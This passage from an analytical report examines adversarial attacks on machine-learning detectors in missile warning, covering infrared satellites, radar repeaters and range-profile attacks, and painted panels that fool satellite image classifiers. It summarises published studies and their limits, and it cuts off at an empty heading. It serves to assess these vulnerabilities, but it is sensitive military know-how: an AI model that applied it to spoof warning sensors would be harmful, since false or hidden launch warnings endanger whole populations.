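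That was an easy version of the task, with one background, constant speed and a point in every frame. In a second round Sinn varied the backgrounds, let several points enter and leave the view, and had the network label every pixel as object or background. Sinn scored the results with the Dice coefficient, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 1 for a perfect result. TP counts the object pixels the network found, FP the background pixels it labeled as object, and FN the object pixels it missed.

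| Network | Simulated scenes | Signal-to-noise ratio | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D, single frames | 500, up to ten points each | 20 | 0.567 |
| 3-D, 32 frames together | 500, up to ten points each | 20 | 0.906 |
| 3-D, 32 frames together | 500, up to ten points each | 10 | 0.161 |
| 3-D, 32 frames together | 3,000, up to five points each | 20 | 0.894 |
| 3-D, 32 frames together | 600, up to five points each | 20 | 0.061 |

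Giving the network a sequence instead of single frames raised the score from 0.567 to 0.906. The 3-D network also had three times as many weights, which may explain part of the gain, but the sequence is the more likely cause. If so, an attacker trying to fool this kind of detector has to get the motion right as well as the look of a single frame. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio ruined the result, and so did cutting the number of training scenes when targets were few. Sinn did not retune the network in either case, so a better one might still work.

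In another trial, a network that Sinn trained with a different loss labelled 93.5% of pixels correctly but was nearly useless. The success rate was misleading because about 93% of the pixels were background, so labelling every pixel as background would have scored almost as well.

Newer detectors do better on public test images. *Infrared Small Target Detection Enhanced by Multi-Dimensional Fusion Attention* describes a network that finds 98.72% of targets in NUDT-SIRST, a standard collection of infrared images with very small targets, and wrongly marks 3.22 pixels in a million. Three older methods that don't use machine learning found between 74% and 92% and wrongly marked between 41 and 344 pixels in a million. Targets filling a few pixels are hard to detect because they have no texture or shape, and deep networks tend to lose them as they shrink the image from layer to layer.

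Even a rate of 3.22 in a million is high for a satellite that watches a whole side of the Earth. At one pixel per square kilometre, the Earth's disc fills about 127 million pixels, so the same rate would produce about 400 false pixels in every frame. The tracking software and the track filter then have to remove nearly all of them.

### Editing infrared images

Digital attacks work against object detectors on infrared images much as they do on ordinary photographs. Kim, Hyun and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at South Korea's defence research agency, tested ten such attacks in *Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning-Based Infrared Object Detection*. They used two collections of thermal road scenes, with about 10,200 and 6,300 images, and adapted attacks on classifiers so that each targeted a single object in the picture, usually the largest.

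On the larger collection, the one-step gradient attack with ε = 0.004 lowered a detector's average precision from 35.8 to 29.4. This score, out of 100, rewards a detector for finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. On a scale from 0 to 1, that ε is about one grey level out of 256. Random noise changed the image about 16 times as much as four computed attacks did on average, but lowered the score by only 0.1 point, compared with 4.0 for the attacks. On the other collection, the most effective barely visible attack lowered the score from 40.4 to 35.0.

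These losses are modest, given that the attackers knew everything about the model. Larger changes to the images brought the drop close to 20 points. When Kim and colleagues fed the altered images to a second detector, most of the effect vanished, and two of the attacks improved detection on the larger collection. They advised attackers to find out which model they face and defenders to conceal it.

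Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, came closer to a military setting. They used the Comanche collection, which has thermal images of ten kinds of target in various weather and clutter, at ranges from 688 to 3,403 metres. Their detector slid a 40-by-74-pixel window across each image to look for targets, and was over 99% accurate on unaltered images. After a gradient-sign attack on the target regions, performance fell by more than 40%. It is unclear how large a change to the images caused this drop. Accuracy held up when ε, which sets the size of the change, was below 0.001 and fell somewhere between 0.001 and 1, a range that includes both invisible changes and ones that overwhelm the image.

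Both attacks change each pixel separately by a small, exact amount. An adversary outside the military data links can alter a satellite's pixels only by changing the heat that reaches its lens. If each pixel covered one square kilometre of ground, the pattern for a single 40-by-74 window would cover nearly 3,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg. The adversary would have to change the temperature of each square kilometre by its own slight amount, and wind would disrupt the pattern.

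### Bulbs, insulation and cold patches

Some researchers have changed the heat itself. Nearly all of them attacked pedestrian detectors, because a person with a thermal camera can test such an attack on a pavement. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) trace the method to a 2021 experiment in which people carried a board of light bulbs that made bright spots in the thermal image. Later teams covered people with aerogel, an insulating material that hides body heat, or put electric heating sheets or hot and cold patches into their clothes.

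Accounts differ on how well the bulbs worked at a distance, even between papers that share authors. Hu and Shi (2023) write in *Adversarial Infrared Curves* that the bulbs worked at various distances, while Tiliwalidi and colleagues write that they could not do so.

Both of these papers use cold patches. A computer draws dark shapes on a thermal image of a person, checks the detector's confidence that a person is there, and adjusts the shapes to lower it. It averages that confidence over changes in viewpoint and brightness, as in the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Someone then sticks cooling patches inside the person's clothing in the same arrangement. The materials cost less than five dollars. The attack succeeds if the detector no longer finds the person.

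| Shape of the cold patches | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Curves (Hu and Shi) | 94.83% | 67.2% |
| Lines (Tiliwalidi and colleagues) | 93.1% | 61.1% |
| Triangles (Tiliwalidi and colleagues) | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| Ellipses (Tiliwalidi and colleagues) | 100% | 96.2% |

The physical success rates for lines, triangles and ellipses are averages over several distances. Except for the ellipses, the attacks succeeded about a third less often in physical tests than on the computer. The computer needed fewer than three tries on average to find an ellipse that worked, compared with about 72 for lines and 113 for triangles. If almost any ellipse works, the attack probably succeeds because a large cold area covers much of the body, which is closer to ordinary concealment than to a computed adversarial example.

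These attacks are described as black-box, but they require the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an adversary could not get from a missile-warning system.

The targets also appeared much larger in the image than a plume would. Hu and Shi kept only pictures of pedestrians more than 120 pixels tall, which left 1,011 of 10,228. At that size, each pixel covers about 1.5 centimetres of the person, so the image can show a curve drawn on them, whereas a target that fills three or four pixels is too small to show any shape.

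### One ten-thousandth of a pixel

Suppose that one pixel covers a square of ground 1 km across. The real value for the American satellites is not public, but the arithmetic is easy to redo for another. A panel 10 metres by 10 metres has an area of 100 square metres, and the pixel covers a million, so the panel fills one ten-thousandth of it. The sensor records only the total, and the panel changes that total by

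relative change = f × (B_panel / B_ground − 1)

where f is the fraction of the pixel that the panel fills, here 0.0001, and B is the brightness of each surface per unit of area.

Even a panel that gave off no heat would dim the pixel by only 0.01%. At a wavelength of 4 µm, an ice-cold panel on ground at 27 °C dims it by about 0.007%. A panel at 47 °C is twice as bright as the ground and brightens the pixel by about 0.01%. Effects this small would be indistinguishable from the sensor's noise and the ordinary variation of the ground. The pedestrian attacks therefore do not work against a sensor in orbit, even if they are made a hundred times larger.

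Heat has no such limit, because brightness at 4 µm climbs steeply with temperature. At that wavelength, a surface at 730 °C, about as hot as flames in a wildfire, gives off roughly 4,500 times as much per square metre as ground at 27 °C. The same 100 square metres would then make the whole pixel about 45% brighter at night. This is how satellites can detect fires that cover a tiny part of one pixel, and an attacker could produce a bright point in the same way without knowing anything about the classifier.

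Brightness alone would not make a fire on the ground look like a launch. The fire stays in place, so it would have the wrong speed and altitude, two of the features the Space Force's track filter uses. It would also have to start and stop like an engine, and have the right colour if the sensor compares bands. In the carbon-dioxide band, where the lower atmosphere is opaque, it might not show up at all.

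A false track is much harder to create with heat alone, because the attacker also has to imitate a missile's motion. That takes a very hot object that climbs and accelerates for a minute or more, which in practice means a rocket. A classifier that labels a rocket as a launch is correct, but the rocket could still mislead the next stage, the judgement of what kind of missile it is and whom it threatens.

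### Hiding a plume

Hiding a launch is even harder than imitating one. A missile can't cover its exhaust the way a pedestrian can wear a cold patch, because the exhaust streams out behind it and spreads as the air thins. Cloud can delay the first detection, but only until the missile climbs through it, which usually happens well before the engines stop.

Another approach would be to brighten the plume's surroundings. Chan's two measures, Z and H, both compare a pixel with its neighbours, so this would lower them just as surely as dimming the plume. But making even one neighbouring one-kilometre pixel rival a plume would take many times the heat of the example above. The missile in the earlier calculation would also be 18 km away within a minute, so a bright background could at most spoil the start of the track.

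The attacker could instead change the missile. A motor that burns more briefly gives the satellite fewer detections, and a smaller missile makes a dimmer plume. Sinn's results show how quickly a detector can fail on a weak signal, though a large ballistic missile is almost certainly far brighter than the points in that simulation. Short-range missiles leave the detector much less margin because they burn briefly and may never climb far above the atmosphere.

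Such changes reduce range or payload, or take years of engineering, and the missile must still reach its target, which limits how much its speed and altitude can differ from those of past launches. An unusual new missile might still get past a filter trained on older ones, as Stengel of Northrop Grumman in effect admitted, but its designers could not check this in advance.

### Blinding the sensor with a laser

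A ground-based laser can overload an infrared satellite's detectors without imitating the heat of a launch, if its wavelength gets through the sensor's filters. This is called dazzling, and it lasts as long as the laser shines on the satellite. A powerful enough laser can damage the detectors permanently.

Either result denies the classifier data rather than causing a classification error. The sensor delivers glare or a blank patch instead of an image, so the classifier has no believable track to judge, and retraining it would not help. That satellite might not report a launch from the affected area, so the outcome can be the same as in a masking attack. But the method is conspicuous. The light has to come from within the satellite's view, which tends to reveal the laser's location, and a crew that suddenly loses sight of a missile field would have good reason to suspect that an attack was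 coming.

A weaker laser might in principle imitate a missile plume, since it would appear to the sensor as a small bright point. But the point would be stationary, and its light would cover only a very narrow range of wavelengths. The narrow beam would also reach only the satellite it was aimed at, so a second satellite watching the same area would not detect it.

### What flares have taught

Infrared decoys have been used much more in air combat than against warning satellites. The simplest heat-seeking missiles steered towards the hottest thing in view, so pilots released flares that burned hotter than their engines. Missile designers responded by improving the seeker, the sensor that guides a missile to its target. They built seekers that compare two infrared bands, and then seekers that form an image and can use the target's shape. Decoy makers adapted in turn. Flares exploit what a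 seeker measures rather than a flaw in its training, so they worked even on the early seekers, which had no learned model.

A flare or burning fuel can look like a missile to the sensors that warn a pilot of an approaching one. Chan describes ultraviolet warning sensors as highly susceptible to such false alarms, and the Air Force tested two infrared bands partly to reduce them.

Deep learning may help missile seekers resist decoys, even though it can also add a weakness. *Deep Learning Techniques for Missile Seeker Automatic Target Recognition* (Westlake, 2020), a project at Cranfield University in England with funding from the missile maker MBDA, began with simulations in which "soft-kill" countermeasures still protected targets against modern imaging seekers. These countermeasures deceive or confuse a missile instead of destroying it. Westlake benchmarked neural networks on simulated and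 real infrared data, aiming to make seekers perform significantly better against countermeasures and clutter. The project was a feasibility study and does not establish that a learned seeker would resist flares in combat.

Flares also have an advantage over decoys meant for satellites. A flare starts with the aircraft's position and speed, so for a moment it moves as the aircraft does. The missile's seeker is close to its target and has only a second or two to distinguish the two, without help from other sensors. A warning satellite can track a suspicious point for a minute or more, which is long enough to show that a fire on the ground is not moving.

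## Warning radars: altering the echo

A ground radar sends out pulses of radio waves and records their echoes, so an attacker can record a pulse and send back an altered copy. This attack has no infrared counterpart because an infrared satellite only receives. Militaries have deceived radars this way for decades. More recently, researchers have shaped the returned signal so that a learned classifier mislabels it, so far only in simulations and on stored data. The hardest part of faking a missile attack is still the older problem of making a false object move through space as a real one would.

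### From echo to trajectory

The delay between pulse and echo gives the range. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, and cover the distance twice, so for a delay τ the range is

R = cτ / 2

An echo that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from an object 1,500 km away. The angle at which the echo reaches the antenna gives the object's direction. If the object is approaching at speed v, the echo's frequency rises by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. This Doppler shift gives the object's speed along the line of sight. The strength of the echo depends on the object's size, shape and material. It also falls with the fourth power of range, so the same object at half the distance returns an echo 16 times as strong.

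A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can also separate the parts of one object. The smallest distance it can resolve is c/2B, where B is the width of the band. A warhead appears as a single peak at 10 MHz, where the resolution is 15 metres, but as a row of peaks at 1 GHz, where it is 15 centimetres. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) describes this "high-resolution range profile" as the projection of the target's scattering centres, the points that reflect most strongly, along the line of sight. Radars that search large volumes of sky generally use narrower bands than those designed to tell objects apart, so a classifier that uses range profiles would suit the Long Range Discrimination Radar better than an older early-warning site.

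Working out where a missile is going takes no machine learning. Once its engines have stopped and it has left the atmosphere, gravity alone determines its motion:

a = −μ r / |r|³

Here r is the missile's position measured from the centre of the Earth, a is its acceleration and μ is a known constant. The missile's position and velocity at any one moment, six numbers in all, determine the rest of its path down to the atmosphere. The software estimates these numbers from the first few detections, predicts where the next detection should be, and uses the difference between the predicted and measured positions to correct the estimate.

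The calculation is harder while the engines burn, because the software doesn't know the thrust. Serakos, in *A Kalman Filter for Tracking Constant Thrust Theater Ballistic Missiles*, notes that the standard tracking filters assume constant velocity or constant acceleration. A rocket with constant thrust has neither, since it gets lighter as it burns fuel. It helps to know which missile is flying, and even that question has a solution without learning. Almogi-Nadler, Oshman and Ben-Asher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Identification of Theater Ballistic Missiles Using Radar Measurements*, used a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each measurement z, the software updates a running score for missile A against missile B:

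S ← S + log[ p(z | A) / p(z | B) ]

The test chooses A when the score rises above an upper limit and B when it falls below a lower one. The engineer sets the limits from the error rates that the user will accept. If both error rates are 1%, the limits are about +4.6 and −4.6. These error rates hold only if the formulas for A and B describe the missiles correctly, so a missile that flies differently from its formula can defeat this test too.

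### Classifying missiles by their motion

Several master's-level projects at Auburn University applied learned classifiers to the same task. Liting (2018), in *Deep Learning, Neural Networks and Aerospace Applications*, simulated flights of three similar short-range rockets with a model that includes the rocket's rotation as well as its path. A deep neural network identified every test flight correctly within milliseconds of flight, and did better than a single-layer network and a classical statistical model. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, simulated longer-range missiles, added radar noise, and smoothed the data with an α-β filter, one of the simple trackers that Serakos found inadequate for accelerating rockets. A support vector machine, a learned model that separates classes with the widest possible gap, again classified all the test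 data correctly.

Perfect scores partly reflect how easy the test was. The training and test flights were simulated, and each classifier chose from a short list of known missiles. A real adversary can build a missile that is not on the list. *Semi-Supervised Multiclass Classification with Novelty Detection* (Dove, 2024) addresses this problem with a two-part method that sorts known missiles into classes and flags flights that fit none of them. The method was over 90% accurate on simulated trajectories, including tests with shortened flights and randomly missing data. Data gaps chosen by an opponent would be a much harder test than random ones.

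Fewer studies use real flights. In *A novel method for training and classification of ballistic and quasi-ballistic missiles*, Singh, Padmanabhan and Agarwal (2013) developed a neural network at an Indian defence research centre on simulated radar measurements and used real radar data for the final validation. Dichter's *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* used 122 launches by three rocket manufacturers, with altitude and speed read once a second from their public webcasts. The program compares part of an unknown flight with every stored flight, stretching or compressing time to get the best match, and classifies it by a vote among the three closest matches. It misidentified the rocket family 12.2% of the time and the destination (suborbital, low orbit or beyond) 12.0% of the time.

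Dichter's program labelled suborbital launches correctly 98% of the time from a single observation and every time after 20 seconds. This accuracy may not hold for intercontinental ballistic missiles, although they are also suborbital. The collection held only nine suborbital launches, and an intercontinental missile flies nearly as fast as a satellite launcher, so it could well resemble the orbital launches more than those nine. The orbital classes were harder to separate. Even after 30 seconds of data, the program misclassified 27.5% of launches beyond low orbit as launches into low orbit. Dichter attributes these errors to the small collection, since a launch on an unusual path has no close match in it and the program has to rely on less similar launches. An adversary can choose an unusual path on purpose, for example by firing a missile higher or flatter than normal.

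Fielded radars may not use such classifiers yet. In *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets*, Tennebø (2022) compared learned models with existing algorithms from the defence company Saab for radars that locate enemy artillery. Tennebø wrote that machine learning was not widely adopted in the field, "at least not publicly".

### Reflectors and repeaters

An attacker can change an echo with objects that reflect radio waves or with a transmitter. The simplest reflector is two or three metal plates at right angles, which send a strong echo straight back and make a small object look large. Chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips, produces a strong echo over a wider area. In the lower atmosphere the strips slow down almost at once and drift with the wind, so a radar can tell them from a missile by their Doppler shift. In space there is no air to slow them, and anything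 a missile releases gently follows nearly the same path as the missile, whatever its weight. Light decoys can therefore work for much of a long-range missile's flight, but they fail when it re-enters the atmosphere.

Chaff and decoys need a rocket to reach that height. They can hide a warhead among other objects or make an attack look larger, but they cannot make a radar report an attack when nobody has launched anything.

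The transmitter of interest is a repeater, which records the radar's pulse and sends it back. To see why a copy works so well, consider how a radar handles its own echoes. It sends a long pulse with a known pattern and then slides that pattern along the received signal, looking for a match. This step, called pulse compression, concentrates a matching echo into a sharp peak and leaves noise spread out. A repeater's copy has the right pattern and gets the same boost. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, write the signal for several false objects as

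x[n] = Σ Aᵢ · s[n − τᵢ] · exp(jφᵢ)

where s is the radar's pulse, and each copy i has its own strength Aᵢ, delay τᵢ and phase φᵢ. Every extra microsecond of delay moves the false object 150 metres farther from the radar. By changing the frequency slightly, the repeater can also give it a false speed.

A repeater needs very little power to imitate a radar echo. Suppose that in the centre of its beam a radar is as strong as a transmitter radiating five billion watts in all directions. An object 1,000 km away with a radar cross-section of one square metre then reflects about 0.4 milliwatts, so a repeater at the same place needs no more than that.

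False objects also make tracking harder. *Multiple Target Tracking*, a student project with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes the goal of tracking as following many targets without confusing them with each other. Reflectors and repeaters, like flares, don't depend on a flaw in a trained model. An attacker who optimises against a learned model can use a smaller or less obvious change, and can alter the label of a real object without hiding it, but has to know or guess how the model works.

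### Attacks on range-profile classifiers

*Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, compares four published attacks on networks that identify objects from range profiles. Three of the attacks used profiles of the same aircraft types, the Soviet-designed An-26 and Yak-42 and a small Cessna jet. The fourth used profiles derived from radar images of ground targets. All the profiles came from existing collections, and none was of a missile.

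The earliest of the four applied an improved version of the one-step gradient attack to every range cell (each position along the profile), and the network labelled an An-26 as a Yak-42. According to Gao and colleagues, changes to every cell are easy to compute but hard to turn into a radio signal. A later method more closely resembled a real repeater. It searched for the few cells where a change most affected the network's output, then added a pulse of chosen strength in each, as a jammer might. The network then labelled the An-26 as a Cessna.

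Even that would be difficult against an object in flight. If each cell is 15 centimetres deep, the attacker has to time the pulse to within about a nanosecond. A range profile also changes when the object turns, and the later method did not account for this. A spent rocket stage tumbles, so the right set of pulses would keep changing.

An attacker needs the exact echo to compute an ordinary adversarial example, but could compute a universal perturbation in advance, because it is a single change that fools the network on many different inputs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, generated such perturbations, some to cause any error and others to cause a specific one.

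Gao and colleagues concluded that most research on radar images and profiles assumed full knowledge of the target network, and that the attacks lacked a reliable physical form. Newer work has not closed this gap. Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, tested attacks on recorded data, using 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target. The attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against a combined defence.

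In *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020) studied classifiers with a very different purpose from missile warning. These use Doppler shifts to recognise what a person is doing from the way they move.

An attacker who only wants to prevent identification may not need adversarial examples. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) explains that after pulse compression the echo, jamming and noise add together in the profile, which makes the target's peaks hard to pick out. It adds that most learned recognisers still assume a clean or only mildly disturbed profile. Ordinary jamming could therefore have much the same effect on identification as a masking attack, but the radar's crew would be more likely to notice it.

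### Disguising the jamming itself

A "cognitive" radar adapts to what it receives, and may use a neural network to identify the type of jamming so that it can choose a countermeasure. If the network picks the wrong type, the countermeasure may fail. *Radar jamming waveform optimization method based on self adaption* describes an early attack designed to cause this error, tested in simulation. It looks for the smallest change to the jamming signal that makes the network misidentify it while keeping the jamming effective.

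Xing and colleagues, also at the National University of Defense Technology, developed a stronger version. Their attack fools networks that recognise jamming, not missiles, and they simulated every signal in the study. They generated 1,000 examples of each of ten kinds of jamming against a radar with a 20-microsecond pulse and a 10 MHz band. They attacked nine networks of three broad designs: convolutional networks, which look for local patterns; recurrent networks, which process a signal in order; and transformers, which relate all parts of a signal to each other. All nine were more than 98% accurate on unaltered signals.

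The method adapts the averaging behind the 3D-printed turtle to radio signals. At each step, the computer cuts the signal into three pieces at random points, shifts each piece slightly in time, and then either adds noise to it or rotates its phase. It calculates how to change the signal to increase the network's error, averages the result over ten random versions, and changes the signal slightly in that direction. After 20 steps, no value in the signal has moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one comparison, cutting the signal into three pieces raised the average success rate on unseen networks from 47.26% to 67.46%.

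Across all 72 pairings of two different networks, the attack succeeded 67.01% of the time, compared with 56.65% for the best earlier method. The success rate depended heavily on the designs of the two networks, as this table shows.

| Network used to compute the attack | Network attacked | Best earlier method | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.34% | 76.85% |
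| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.55% | 52.73% |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.55% | 60.07% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 36.95% | 42.55% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.38% | 66.50% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.37% | 71.17% |

These rates are far higher than the 7% to 20% that Mamede and colleagues measured between deepfake detectors, probably in part because the nine networks appear to have learned from the same simulated signals. The attacker in the study also knows the format of the target's input. An adversary facing a foreign radar would have to guess its training data and perhaps the format too.

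Xing and colleagues also simulated the signal's path to the receiver. The attack kept a 100% success rate despite clock errors of up to 30 samples and arbitrary phase changes. But this test started from 256 examples that the team had already screened, so it shows only that working examples survive these distortions and doesn't measure how often the attack works. In the example they examined, pulse compression left the strongest false peak unchanged, while the background noise rose by 5.8 decibels. They consider this rise small enough for the radar's detection software to tolerate, but it is nearly a fourfold increase in power, and a radar that monitors its own noise level might well register it.

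Computing one altered signal took 0.8 seconds on average, 40,000 times the length of the pulse. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow for combat and that they have not yet modelled signals arriving by several paths or the full effects of fast-moving platforms. They leave tests with real radio equipment to future work.

*Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) concerns fooling networks that recognise the type of a radar's signal. This could help a radar avoid recognition, but it does not affect how a warning radar classifies a missile.

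### A false missile has to fall like a real one

A repeater can vary the apparent distance of a false object but not its direction, because the signal comes from wherever the repeater is. This is a severe restriction against a strategic radar, because the Earth's curvature hides anything low and distant. An object 2,000 km away has to be roughly 300 km up before the radar can detect it, and an aircraft flying at an altitude of 10 km disappears below the horizon at about 400 km. To imitate a distant missile, the attacker therefore needs a transmitter in space or one fairly near the radar.

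An aircraft carrying a transmitter near the radar would have trouble matching a missile's motion across the sky. A missile 1,500 km away that crosses the view at 5 km a second moves about 0.19 degrees a second, while an aircraft 300 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, moves about 0.06. The false object would lag behind the path implied by its apparent distance and speed. Radar antennas also pick up weak signals from outside the main beam, and a strong transmitter on the ground could try to exploit that, but it would have to time its signals to the beam's movements. Many radars also have extra antennas to detect this kind of interference.

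A satellite moves fast enough, but the radar's owner probably already has its orbit in a catalogue, and the false object would share the satellite's path across the sky. The remaining option is a rocket, but that requires a real launch, which infrared satellites can detect.

After the software has estimated the six numbers that describe an object's trajectory, every later range, direction and Doppler shift has to agree with them. The Doppler shift also has to match the rate at which the range changes. The software predicts the trajectory from the law of gravity, and an attacker can't find a weakness in that law by training a substitute model.

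The check is weak when a repeater on a real missile creates a false object close behind it. If the missile is 1,000 km away and the false object is 1.5 km behind it, the false object moves almost exactly as a real one would. A single radar would struggle to reject it by its motion, so one missile could look like several. A second radar would help little when the gap is that small. If it was also 1,000 km from the missile and the two radars' lines of sight crossed at 60 degrees, the directions from the second radar to the repeater and to the false object would differ by less than a tenth of a degree. If the false object was 500 km behind the missile, the difference would be about 19 degrees, and the second radar would expose it immediately.

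Motion also matters for masking attacks, because changing a warhead's label does not change where it is going. If the software calculates the point of impact first and reports anything heading for defended territory, a warhead that the classifier labels "debris" still sets off a warning. To prevent that, the attacker would have to hide the object from the radar or spoil the measurements of its position.

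This protection disappears if the classifier acts before the trajectory calculation. In Liting's design, the network first identifies the missile and its label determines which tracking program runs, so a wrong label could make the predicted landing point wrong, at least while the missile's engines burn. The contractor TSC's project to stop missile-defence radars from wasting time on harmless objects carries a different risk. If a radar stops tracking whatever its classifier labels harmless, an attacker who fools the classifier early may never face the ballistic check.

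## Satellite images of launchers and bases

Infrared satellites and warning radars can detect a missile only after its launch. Intelligence agencies also search satellite images for earlier signs, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrison or fuel lorries gathering at a pad. In a sharp image a launcher fills a couple of hundred pixels, so a classifier could be misled by painted patterns and small metal objects that would have no effect on an infrared warning satellite. In experiments, such tricks have misled image classifiers far more often on a computer than outdoors. Nets and dummy launchers can achieve much of the same effect without any knowledge of the classifier.

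### Hours or days to check

Commercial satellites that show objects about five metres across already cover an average place in the northern hemisphere several times a day. Some take optical images, and others carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image from radar echoes collected along the satellite's path and works at night and through cloud. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers outside government discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021.

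Unlike silos, mobile launchers move, so finding them means searching large areas repeatedly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and isr*, takes up the political scientists Lieber and Press's argument that satellites and other sensors now produce more data than any pool of analysts could process, and adds that software can search it continuously. Governments are interested in such software, and Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* about using computer vision in intelligence and war. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes Chinese software that splits an order to analyse a port into steps such as ship detection and vessel classification, and flags ship activity without human intervention. Ships at a quay are much easier to recognise,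 however, than a launcher lorry parked under trees.

Errors in this search occur before any launch, so analysts have more time to catch them than they would with a false launch alarm or a missed launch. An analyst who receives a report of launchers in a forest clearing can open the image, compare it with last week's and request a new one. Getting the new image takes hours, or days if the sky is cloudy and no radar satellite is free.

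The new image may not show whether the detection was real. A launcher that drives at 40 km an hour for two hours could be anywhere within 80 km, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. An empty clearing could therefore mean either that the detection was false or that a real launcher has left.

Even a correct detection is ambiguous, since launchers also go out for exercises. A government that believed a false report might put its own forces on alert, and the other side could detect that and respond in kind. If the classifier misses real launchers, the government loses time to prepare, but the infrared satellites would still detect a launch. Errors in classifying satellite images can also affect launch warning, because a crew told that launchers are dispersing will probably take a doubtful infrared track more seriously. The engine the Defense Innovation Unit has requested would process both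 kinds of data.

### One panel, many pictures

An attacker who alters the ground has to fool every satellite picture of it, in different seasons and light. Czaja and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, addressed this problem in a 2018 study. They attacked an existing network that assigns a whole satellite image to one of 63 kinds of place. They kept 66 of the about 12,000 places in a public collection, each with at least eight pictures that the network classified correctly. They left out pictures with heavy cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle.

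The attack was a flat, opaque square that the team pasted over the centre of each picture in software. It consisted of cells half a metre wide, each with one colour. A computer chose the colours by minimising

Σᵢ L( xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ(r), target ) + penalty

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture of the place, tᵢ(r) is the square r scaled to match that picture, and ⊕ means pasting the square over the picture. L is the network's loss for the label the attacker wants, which was "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park". The penalty keeps the square's colours and edges close to those of the ground beneath it.

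The team computed each square from one or four pictures of the place. The table gives the percentage of pictures that received the attacker's label and the percentage that received any wrong label.

| Width of square | Attacker's label, one picture used | Any wrong label, one picture used | Attacker's label, four pictures used | Any wrong label, four pictures used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 38.1% | 31.3% | 51.7% |
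| 40 m | 15.5% | 43.2% | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 67.3% |

These rates seem to cover every picture of a place, including those used to compute the square. One picture is 12.5% of a set of eight, and four are 50%. Much of the success could therefore come from pictures used to compute the square, and the rate for a satellite's next pass may be much lower. One square made the network label a helipad "office building" in one picture, but not in another that looked almost the same.

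Some of the errors in the columns for any wrong label may have nothing to do with the computed colours. A square 50 metres wide hides whatever lies under it, and Czaja and colleagues report no result for a plain square of the same size.

Attacks tended to fail on large places such as stadiums and amusement parks. The software resizes every picture to the same number of pixels, so a square panel of fixed width covers fewer pixels when the place is large. The tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and did not use real painted panels.

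### Making a clear sky look cloudy

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth's surface at any time, and sending images of them wastes a satellite's limited bandwidth to the ground. The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 satellite therefore carried a small network, CloudScout, that labelled each image cloudy or not cloudy, and the satellite sent down only those labelled not cloudy. An attacker who gets a clear image labelled cloudy hides everything in it, because no analyst or other software will receive the image.

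Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, rebuilt this network from its published description and designed a painted panel to fool it. Their version was 95.07% accurate. It used three of the 13 wavelength bands that Europe's Sentinel-2A satellite records, including one in the near infrared, which people cannot see. A panel could therefore blend in with the ground to a human eye but look like cloud to the detector.

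To keep the panel realistic, the team measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and allowed only mixtures of them. The computer then minimised

L = Ψ + αΦ + βΩ

Ψ falls as the detector's confidence in the label "cloud" rises. Φ is small when each cell of the panel is close to one of the measured paints, and Ω is small when the panel's visible colours match the surrounding hills or desert. The weights α and β set how much Φ and Ω count.

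The team pasted the panels into 400 clear scenes that it had not used to compute them. The detector had labelled all 400 clear before the attack.

| Constraints on the panel | Scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| Any colours, including impossible ones | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 19% |
| Close to a single paint, camouflaged for hills | 28% |
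| Close to a single paint, camouflaged for desert | 37% |

Each change that made the panel more practical to build and hide weakened the attack, but the final version still worked on 63% of scenes. The panel filled only 4% of the image, although the team had trained the detector to label a scene cloudy only if clouds covered more than 70% of it.

On the ground, that 4% is a square 2 km on each side. One coat of paint would take 400,000 litres, at ten square metres per litre. Du and colleagues point out that some solar farms and airports are larger, but they could not afford to build the panel or arrange for a satellite to photograph it, so they tested it only digitally. Four panels, each 1 km wide, have the same total area but worked much less well. The detector still labelled 62% of scenes clear when the four panels were close together and 87% when they were far apart. The attack failed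 almost completely against a detector that used all 13 bands, which still labelled 96% of scenes clear.

The panel's size is a serious drawback for a missile base, because analysts look for new construction and other satellites would photograph four square kilometres of it. A site that one satellite always classifies as cloudy, even when weather satellites show a clear sky, would also attract attention. The study is more important as a warning about design, because an attacker who fools a network that discards data on board the satellite can get images deleted before anyone checks them.

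### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

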